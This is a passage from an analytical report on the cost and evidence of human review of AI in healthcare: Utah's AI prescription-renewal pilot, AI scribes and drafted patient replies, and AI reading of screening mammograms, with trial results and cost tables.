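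The next table shows what it costs to rule out lower failure rates, at the assumed two minutes per review.

| Failure rate ruled out | Clean cases needed | Physician time | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 | 8 hours | $1,250 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 33 hours | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours | $1.5 million |

Phases one and two take only about 42 hours of physician time, if the agreement's count of patients applies and each patient makes one request. But they cannot show that serious harm is rare enough to stop checking for it. A 0.3% failure rate would be tolerable if each failure were a missing laboratory result that turned out to be normal, but not if each were a serious bleed, since that would allow up to 3,000 bleeds per million renewals.

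Reviewing one recommended renewal costs $5 under the assumptions above. If the review catches every failure, it is worth paying for whenever the failure rate times the loss per failure is more than $5. At a failure rate of 0.3%, review is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $1,700, and a hospital admission can easily cost more than that. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the loss would have to exceed $50,000. The true rate may be far below 0.3%, in which case reviewing every renewal would waste money, but 1,000 clean cases are too few to show that.

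The pilot will not establish it soon either. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that rate it would take more than 37 years to reach 30,000. Doctronic could reach that number much faster by operating in more states, and it has been in talks with Arizona and Wyoming.

The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles, to 2.4% after 250 cases. Some harm appears only weeks after the patient starts the new supply, so a physician who reads the interview on the day cannot spot it. The reviewed cases must also resemble the later ones. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have one or two patients, which is almost no evidence about any one drug. Counting 250 requests in each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic describes, improves on this, though a common blood pressure drug could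 still account for most of its group.

In Doctronic's favour, nobody demands 30,000 clean cases from a clinician who approves renewals from a queue. Ordinary renewals go wrong too, and a patient who can't get one may stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If the AI prevents even a few such lapses, it could do more good than harm even at a failure rate that sounds alarming. But about three months into the pilot, the state wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

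### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and interactions, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in its own letter, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

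The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI's questions covered the checks the board had listed. They added that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care.

This last reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to phase three. The board was worried about renewals that no physician reads, which are the pilot's goal. The officials did offer to examine the data with the board, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

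### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the AI decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but a doctor's electronic record may also contain blood pressure readings, kidney and liver tests, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy memo gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and may not mention it.

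The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or see the patient in a free video visit, before the AI renewed anything. It could require Doctronic only to recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The office chose the second option, partly because a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without a full record, so a strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard.

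That comparison is only partly fair, as the memo acknowledges. An emergency doctor without the record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The pilot also covers long-term treatment, where past test results matter most. The patient's own doctor may not notice a problem either, because Doctronic does not alert them to the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor, though it does send the refill data to Surescripts.

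Missing records also limit what the physicians' reviews can prove. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't know their kidneys are failing, neither the AI nor the reviewer will find out from the interview. The case then counts as an agreement, and even 30,000 such agreements would provide little evidence about errors that are visible only in the record.

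For the riskier drugs, the office proposed bringing physicians back in. It wrote in its memo that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposed laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed a first supply of only 30 days, questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about day 90 and another review twice a year. Doctronic charges $39 for a physician visit, almost as much as it charges for ten renewals by the AI.

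## AI drafts of clinical notes, patient messages and radiology reports

The doctors who reviewed renewals in Utah saw only what the AI had gathered. Clinicians who review an AI draft of a visit note, a reply to a patient or a radiology report can usually check it against the source, because they were at the visit or have the chart or scan. They read and edit the draft before it enters the record or reaches the patient. But going back to the source takes time, and examining it was often most of the work before AI wrote the drafts.

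### What a proper check requires

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note. The clinician checks the draft mainly against memory, which works well for some errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes notes of telephone consultations in which two commercial scribes had documented a physical examination, an error that a doctor who has just put down the phone will spot. A missing allergy is harder to notice because nothing in the draft points to it, and harder still in the evening after a full day of patients. If there is a transcript, the doctor can read it, but a 15-minute conversation runs to perhaps 2,000 words. Reading that takes about eight minutes, while physicians in a trial at UCLA took less than five minutes to write a whole note.

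A reply to a patient has to agree with the chart. If a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen, someone must check her other medicines and her kidney tests, whether a clinician or an AI drafts the answer. The clinician may also need to check who wrote the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers one test of GPT-4 on messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model detected this only 76% of the time.

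A radiologist reviewing an AI-drafted report has to check it against the image, because the sentence "the lungs are clear" reads the same whether or not there is a nodule. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares this review to a senior radiologist's check of a trainee's report.

Suppose it takes time S to consult the source, W to write the text by hand, and D to read and correct a draft. The original cost is S + W and the review cost is S + D, so the review ratio is

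(S + D) / (S + W).

Suppose a clinician needs three minutes to read the chart before replying to a patient, then either one minute to type the reply or half a minute to correct an AI draft. The reply takes 3.5 minutes with the draft and 4 without it, a ratio of 0.875. A perfect draft that took no time to read would only lower the ratio to 0.75, because the clinician would still have to read the chart. A clinician who skips the chart lowers it to 0.125 and appears to work eight times faster.

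In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but review took no less time than before because they still had to verify everything. Three physicians are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result matches what the formula predicts when S is large.

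### Trials of AI scribes

AI scribes have the best evidence of the three, including two randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla over two months, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so only about 23 seconds of the saving is attributable to Nabla. The saving with DAX was too small to distinguish from zero.

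*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested Abridge's AI scribe with 66 practitioners in Wisconsin. They started in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Those using the scribe spent about 20 minutes less per day on documentation.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared how adopters' and non-adopters' time use changed. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe.

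| Study | Clinicians | Documentation time saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 238 in three groups | 9.5% (about 23 seconds a note) | 1.8% to 17.2% |
| UCLA, DAX | same trial | 1.7% | 9.4% saved to 5.9% lost |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | 66 | 20 minutes a day | 15 to 26 minutes |
| Five health systems, several scribes | 8,581 | 16 minutes per 8 hours of patient time | 14 to 18 minutes |

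At UCLA, physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, and the 23-second saving is an average over all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits where they used it, each drafted note saved about 78 seconds. Reviewing and correcting a draft would then have taken roughly 0.7 times as long as writing a note. The Wisconsin practitioners, who had to be willing to use the scribe to join the study, used it for a median of 71% of notes, which probably explains part of their larger saving.

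Clinicians may also do some of the checking during time that these studies don't count as documentation. In the five health systems, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, but total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time for other tasks, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy or answering messages.

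Careful editing of an AI draft can take as much time as the draft saves. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulated visits in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The UCLA physicians took about as long to write a note from scratch, although their visits may have been very different. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes another simulation, in which documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit but the visits did not become significantly shorter.

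### Replies to patients

The case for drafted replies is weaker. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of them. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the work had become lighter.

AI drafts took time to review partly because they were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves. A doctor can type "Yes, keep taking it" in a few seconds, while a polite draft of 150 words takes more than half a minute to read. Clinicians who use drafts spend less time writing but more time reading, so a study that timed only the typing would overstate the time saved.

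Researchers at Dartmouth went further and concluded that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes their analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The team compared AI-generated replies with real ones and apparently did not time anyone, so the conclusion is an inference from how much a physician would have to change. The inference is believable, because a physician given a well-written but clinically wrong draft has to check the chart, decide what to advise and write a new reply.

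### Radiology reports

Radiologists have reported larger time savings, mostly in small studies. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience reported on 30 brain scans in 27.9 minutes with AI and 42.9 without, a saving of half a minute per scan. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time radiologists reported spending on a CT scan and its report halved, from 26.25 minutes to 13.13.

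The CT radiologists said they had first examined each scan carefully themselves and had missed nothing that the AI then found. If so, S was unchanged and the whole 13-minute saving came from writing, which must originally have taken at least half of the total time. That is possible for a long structured report. But a radiologist who has a draft may also examine the scan more quickly without realising it, and the total time doesn't show whether this happened.

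In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from an AI draft wrote slightly better reports than colleagues without one, with quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12 respectively. A senior radiologist reviewed, revised and finalised every report in both groups. Senior review is therefore a cost with or without AI drafts, and the hospital can avoid it only by deciding that it no longer needs the review.

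AI drafts are now nearly as accurate as human reports, at least for chest X-rays. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of AI reports and 11.0% of human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a larger comparison in which readers judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports had missed something. With rates this similar, a radiologist who reads the scan before the draft may well catch more than the radiologist or the AI would alone, but one who reads the draft first and looks at the scan only to confirm it may sign off on the AI's mistakes.

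### Errors that clinicians miss

The number of errors found in a scribe's drafts depends on who counts and how. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, and two AI models then tried to refute every suspected error. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed error, or 24.8% excluding invented names and dates where a patient record would have supplied the real ones.

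Physicians who rate their own notes find fewer problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. More than 80% had no significant errors. Bala (2026) puts the share without serious errors at 94.7%. Among the exceptions, Bala describes one draft that recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it and another that told a patient to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed.

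The physicians could rate only the errors they noticed, so researchers have also planted errors in drafts to see how many reviewers miss. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is surprising if omissions are harder to see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, probably accounts for some of the misses.

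Reviewers can miss important omissions even with the source open. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CARE*), clinicians checked AI summaries of medical records against the source and found 50.4% of the important omissions. When software marked likely omissions, 79.0% were either marked by the software or found by the clinicians, and the reviews took no longer.

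Bedi and colleagues set the same software to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. For discharge summaries, which condense many notes into one, it had to mark 66% of the sentences in the source, so a clinician who followed every mark would reread most of the record.

Other results are more encouraging. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition, but a garbled word may be easier to notice than a fluent false statement. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

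The same audit found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the item the AI had omitted, so it would be unfair to attribute all six omissions to the AI. But UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison in which AI notes scored consistently lower than clinicians' notes, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

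The scribe trials measured time far better than they measured errors. At UCLA, physicians reported in a survey that they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies. In Wisconsin, an AI model apparently scored the notes, which averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using AI models as judges of clinical notes. When shown a complete note and the same note with a fact removed, the judges scored the incomplete one lower between 50% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study did not test the Wisconsin judge, but a high thoroughness score from an AI model is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

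A time saving doesn't show whether an AI scribe is worth using unless the trial also counts errors. A physician who signed every draft unread would have had the shortest times in any of these trials.

### What 23 seconds a note is worth

The UCLA figures give a rough idea of how few extra errors would cancel the gain. The Nabla group had 23,653 visits in two months among about 79 physicians, or roughly 150 notes per physician a month. Saving 23 seconds per note gives each physician 57.5 minutes a month, worth $144 at the $2.50 a minute assumed for the Utah physicians. The trial's results don't include a software price, so the table assumes $100 per physician a month. It also assumes that an escaped error costs either $25, for ten minutes spent correcting the record, or $250, for an unnecessary appointment and some tests.

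| Time saved per note | Value per month | Gain after software | Extra errors per 1,000 notes that cancel the gain, at $25 each | The same, at $250 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (low end of the interval) | $25 | −$75 | – | – |
| 23 seconds (best estimate) | $144 | $44 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 42 seconds (high end) | $263 | $163 | 43 | 4.3 |

On the best estimate, one extra $250 error about every six months cancels the gain. At $200 a month, the software would lose money even without counting errors.

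The physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits, which comes to about 44 drafted notes a month each. One extra $250 error in about every 250 of these drafts would cancel the gain. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, a physician receives about 2.3 such drafts a month. If each missed error costs $250 and handwritten notes never contain such errors, the physician would have to catch about 93% of them for the scribe to break even, far more than physicians caught in the planted-error experiment.

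That conclusion no longer holds if handwritten notes also contain serious errors. If 3% of them do, catching about 36% of the AI's errors is enough, and the physicians in the experiment came close to that. Whether the scribe pays for itself therefore depends largely on the error rate of handwritten notes, which the trial did not measure. Many missed errors will also do no harm, which would bring the average cost below $250.

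The Wisconsin result leaves much more room for errors. The twenty minutes saved each day are worth about $51, or $46 after subtracting the same software price. The practitioners saw about 50 patients a week, which means ten notes a day. At that rate, the gain would disappear if about one note in 54 contained an extra error costing $250.

These calculations value a saved minute at what the physician costs, but a hospital gains that money only if it can use the minute. In the five health systems, clinicians with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week, and Rotenstein and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $167 a month per clinician. Saving sixteen minutes a day, valued at $2.50 a minute, would come to about $800 a month. The rest of the saved time may still have been valuable, but it brought in no visit revenue.

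The financial case is much stronger where the AI replaces a human scribe. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each practitioner who stopped using one. A clinician with a human scribe already had a draft to check before signing, so the AI only has to be about as accurate as the scribe it replaced.

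### Lower fatigue

Many clinicians value an AI scribe even if it saves them little time. At UCLA, DAX saved no measurable time, but its users' workload ratings fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale compared with the control group (95% interval 8 to 72). Ratings from Nabla's users fell by about 32 points. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Afshar and Baumann's team later interviewed ten of them, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

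If the DAX physicians saved about four seconds a note, worth $25 a month, a hospital paying $100 a month would in effect be spending the other $75 to reduce fatigue. That seems a reasonable price if it makes even a few doctors less likely to resign.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The doctors rated their own fatigue, and they necessarily knew whether an AI was writing their notes. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Most physicians in that study reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the system logs showed 13.6 fewer minutes a day spent on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. *Cognitive Workload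 and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the studies and concludes that burnout might not improve at all in a new setting.

The randomised results are still hard to dismiss, especially for DAX, where workload fell without clearly saving time. After a long clinic, correcting a text is probably less tiring than writing one. But some of the relief could come from doctors no longer going back over the visit in their heads, which is how they would notice that the allergy is missing.

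## AI as a reader of screening mammograms

Most European breast screening programmes already pay for two radiologists to read each mammogram. If they disagree or see something doubtful, a further reader or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reading checks the first by repeating it from scratch, so its review ratio is about 1. An AI that reads mammograms can save money by replacing part of this existing check, whereas an AI scribe produces a draft that somebody has to check.

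### Double reading

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how Norway's screening programme reads mammograms. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, and the programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%. The second reading is less independent in southern Sweden, where the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.

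Most second readings only confirm that a normal mammogram is normal. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,270 second readings.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on AI in this role comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. Half had the usual double reading. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

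The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39% of that group, so they were willing to overrule the software.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

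| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, as it had in the interim results for the first 80,000 women. The radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

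### What the trial shows about safety

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI arrangement if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, is just inside that limit and would mean about one more interval cancer per 3,200 women. This is good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings in this way without missing many more cancers that surface within two years.

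The higher share of cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group may also, by chance, have had more cancers to find.

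The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. Results from the next screening round should show whether finding these cancers early prevents advanced ones. The published results do not show whether fewer women die.

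The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI's score, its marks and the switch to one reader, because all three were introduced together. It tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. Radiologists may check less carefully after years of working with a reliable system, a form of automation bias that a 20-month trial could miss. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the main result is not direct evidence about letting the AI decide alone.

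### What the saved readings are worth

Radiologists read mammograms quickly, which limits how much money AI can save. In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. They assumed a rate of 50 an hour and estimated from the interim data that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. In Norway, where the screening database records reading times, Hovda and colleagues found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41, after excluding readings longer than ten minutes. At 41 seconds per reading, the estimated saving in MASAI would be about 2.6 months.

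Even that may be too high, because the AI removes second readings of the least suspicious examinations, which probably take less time to read than average.

In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a radiologist at €79 an hour, the AI licence at €1.90 per examination and a recall at €371. They estimate that radiologists in their region read 29 examinations an hour, or one every 124 seconds, which is three times the Norwegian mean. An outside company charges €4.80 per reading.

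The next table applies these prices to MASAI's results. Per 1,000 women, the AI route needed 920 fewer readings and led to about 1.5 more recalls.

| Cost of one reading | Saved on readings | AI licence | Extra recalls | Net saving per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.90 (41 seconds) | €828 | €1,900 | €556 | −€1,628 |
| €1.32 (60 seconds) | €1,211 | €1,900 | €556 | −€1,245 |
| €2.72 (124 seconds) | €2,506 | €1,900 | €556 | €50 |
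| €4.80 (outside company) | €4,416 | €1,900 | €556 | €1,960 |

Whether the AI saves money in screening therefore depends almost entirely on what a reading costs. It clearly saves money for a hospital that is short of radiologists and sends its mammograms to an outside company. For a hospital whose own staff read at the Norwegian speed, the licence costs more than twice as much as the readings it replaces.

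The AI can still be good value when it costs more than it saves. It found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so even in the first row each extra cancer costs about €1,150 to find. At the same price per reading, a human second reader costs about €2,000 for each extra cancer. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies and the AI's extra cancers may be less dangerous on average.

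### Recalls can cost more than readings

One recall costs as much as 137 readings at Lyth and colleagues' prices, so a small change in the recall rate can affect the total cost more than a large cut in reading. In MASAI, most of the extra spending on recalls was worthwhile, because 76 of the 83 extra women recalled had cancer.

Hovda and colleagues make the same comparison in radiologists' time, assuming one minute for each reading and one hour for each recall. Replacing one of Norway's two readers with AI would save 3.3 work-years across the country, or only 4.5% of the total workload at the breast centres. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, radiologists would spend 4.6 more work-years on them, and the programme would lose time overall. It would break even at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

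Recalls can also fall. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites results from Denmark, where AI use was accompanied by a one-third drop in radiologists' reading workload and a fall in false alarms from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened. At the Swedish price, avoiding those false alarms would save about €2,800 per 1,000 women. That is more than the value of MASAI's 920 saved readings in every row of the table except the last.

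Fully replacing one of the two readers with AI may also save less than half the reading time, presumably because people still have to settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* puts the saving from replacing the second reader with Google's system at 32%, based on a simulation on 115,973 British mammograms. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that its threshold for flagging a mammogram needed recalibrating. Hospitals would have to pay for that kind of testing on top of the licence.

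### Lifetime costs

Most of the savings in economic models come from assuming that cancers will be treated earlier or that readings are expensive, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 women from the age of 40, with two radiologists reading any examination that scored 8 or more. The €20,703 saved on reading was almost equal to the €20,840 spent on licences. AI still saved €59,320 overall in the model, because treating cancer earlier costs less, and it added 10.8 years of healthy life across the group.

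To get this result, the researchers assumed that every extra cancer the AI found at screening would otherwise have been an interval cancer. This assumption roughly halves the rate of interval cancers in the model, whereas MASAI later found a fall of 12% that may be due to chance. If the savings on treatment shrink in proportion, they come to about €15,000 per 1,000 women over their lifetimes and are much less certain.

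A British model is more favourable to AI and relies on a very high price per human reading. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, use £25.11 for each human reading and £5.91 for each AI reading, of which only £2.02 is the licence. The rest covers computer systems, governance and staff time. Over a woman's lifetime, replacing one reader saves £31 and replacing both saves £160, while adding AI to two human readers costs £73 more.

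The average radiologist's salary in the model is £113,962, or about £71 an hour for someone who works 1,600 hours a year. At that rate, the £25.11 cost per reading would pay for 21 minutes of work. Hill and Roadevin adjusted that figure for workload, the mix of staff and the cost of settling disagreements, so it covers more than the reading itself, but it is hard to reconcile with readings that take 41 seconds. If the only cost of a reading were the radiologist's time, AI at £5.91 per reading would save money only on readings longer than five minutes.

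The model's result that using AI alone is certain to be the best value also depends on the price per reading. The estimated effect of AI alone on health ranges from slightly harmful to slightly beneficial. At the standard British value of £20,000 for a year of healthy life, even the harmful end of that range is equivalent to a loss of only about £15 per woman, far less than the saving of £160. If readings were cheap, most of that saving would disappear.

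*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, by contrast, concludes that AI with a radiologist is a better choice than AI alone. In its model, AI alone finds more cancers but leads to higher costs after screening.

### Countries with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for AI to replace. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables* explains that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. AI therefore only adds cost unless it makes that radiologist faster.

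At the Swedish prices, the AI would have to save 87 seconds per examination to pay for its licence, more than twice the length of the average Norwegian reading. If a radiologist cost three times as much per hour, 29 seconds would be enough. Such a saving is more plausible for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that takes longer to read.

The stronger argument for AI in these countries is that it finds more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in South Korea's single-reader programme, where radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. At €1.90 per examination, each extra cancer would cost about €2,750 to find. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification* notes that companies increasingly market such software directly to patients for a fee,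 which could leave poorer women with less checking.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so the largest possible saving in reading time would come from letting AI clear the lowest-risk ones without a radiologist. MASAI's interim data give an idea of how many cancers this would miss. Of the 39,996 examinations in the AI group, 30,464 (76%) received a risk score of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one per 5,000 examinations. Among examinations that scored 10, they found one per 14.

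If the AI had cleared those 30,464 examinations alone, the programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. Because six is a small count, the same experiment could plausibly have produced anything from two to 13. The radiologists may also have missed cancers in this group, since only one of them read each examination and knew its score was low.

Radiologists recalled 259 women from the low-scoring group, and 253 of them did not have cancer. Skipping the readings and recalls would have saved about €81,000 to €179,000. The lower figure uses 41-second readings and assumes that the programme would still recall up to 114 women who had reported symptoms such as a lump. That is a saving of €14,000 to €30,000 for each cancer that would have been missed.

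That is not much money for a missed cancer. In Lyth and colleagues' model, treating a woman whose cancer has spread costs about €22,750 a year, not counting the years of life she loses. But the next screening might catch some of the six in time, and the 253 women would avoid a frightening recall. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the missed cancers would become dangerous within two years, which can't be determined from these data.

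Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women. The AI cleared about two-thirds of the examinations alone, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The AI could still have missed cancers in the examinations it cleared, because the extra cancers found with AI support in the remaining third could have outnumbered them.

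Recalls in the Spanish study rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. At the Swedish prices, the seven extra recalls per 1,000 women cost about €2,600 and the licences another €1,900. Avoiding readings saves only about €1,100 if each takes 41 seconds, or €3,500 if each takes 124 seconds. Even with most mammograms not read by a radiologist, the programme would spend about €1,000 to €3,400 more per 1,000 women at the screening stage and find one more cancer.

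Removing radiologists from the low-risk readings is also legally uncertain in Europe. Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of medical decisions made by AI, so they treat replacing one of two readers as the largest reduction in human reading currently possible. They add that "overseen" still needs defining and that a looser definition might let AI clear low-risk mammograms alone. In Britain, the EDITH trial is to test AI in breast screening on nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Hill and Roadevin.

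The law has gone further in allowing AI to read chest X-rays without a radiologist than mammograms, but doing so saves less work. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It correctly cleared 120 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, and wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Only 28% of the X-rays were normal, so even a perfect tool could not have cleared more than that.

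## The price of an independent structural check in Germany

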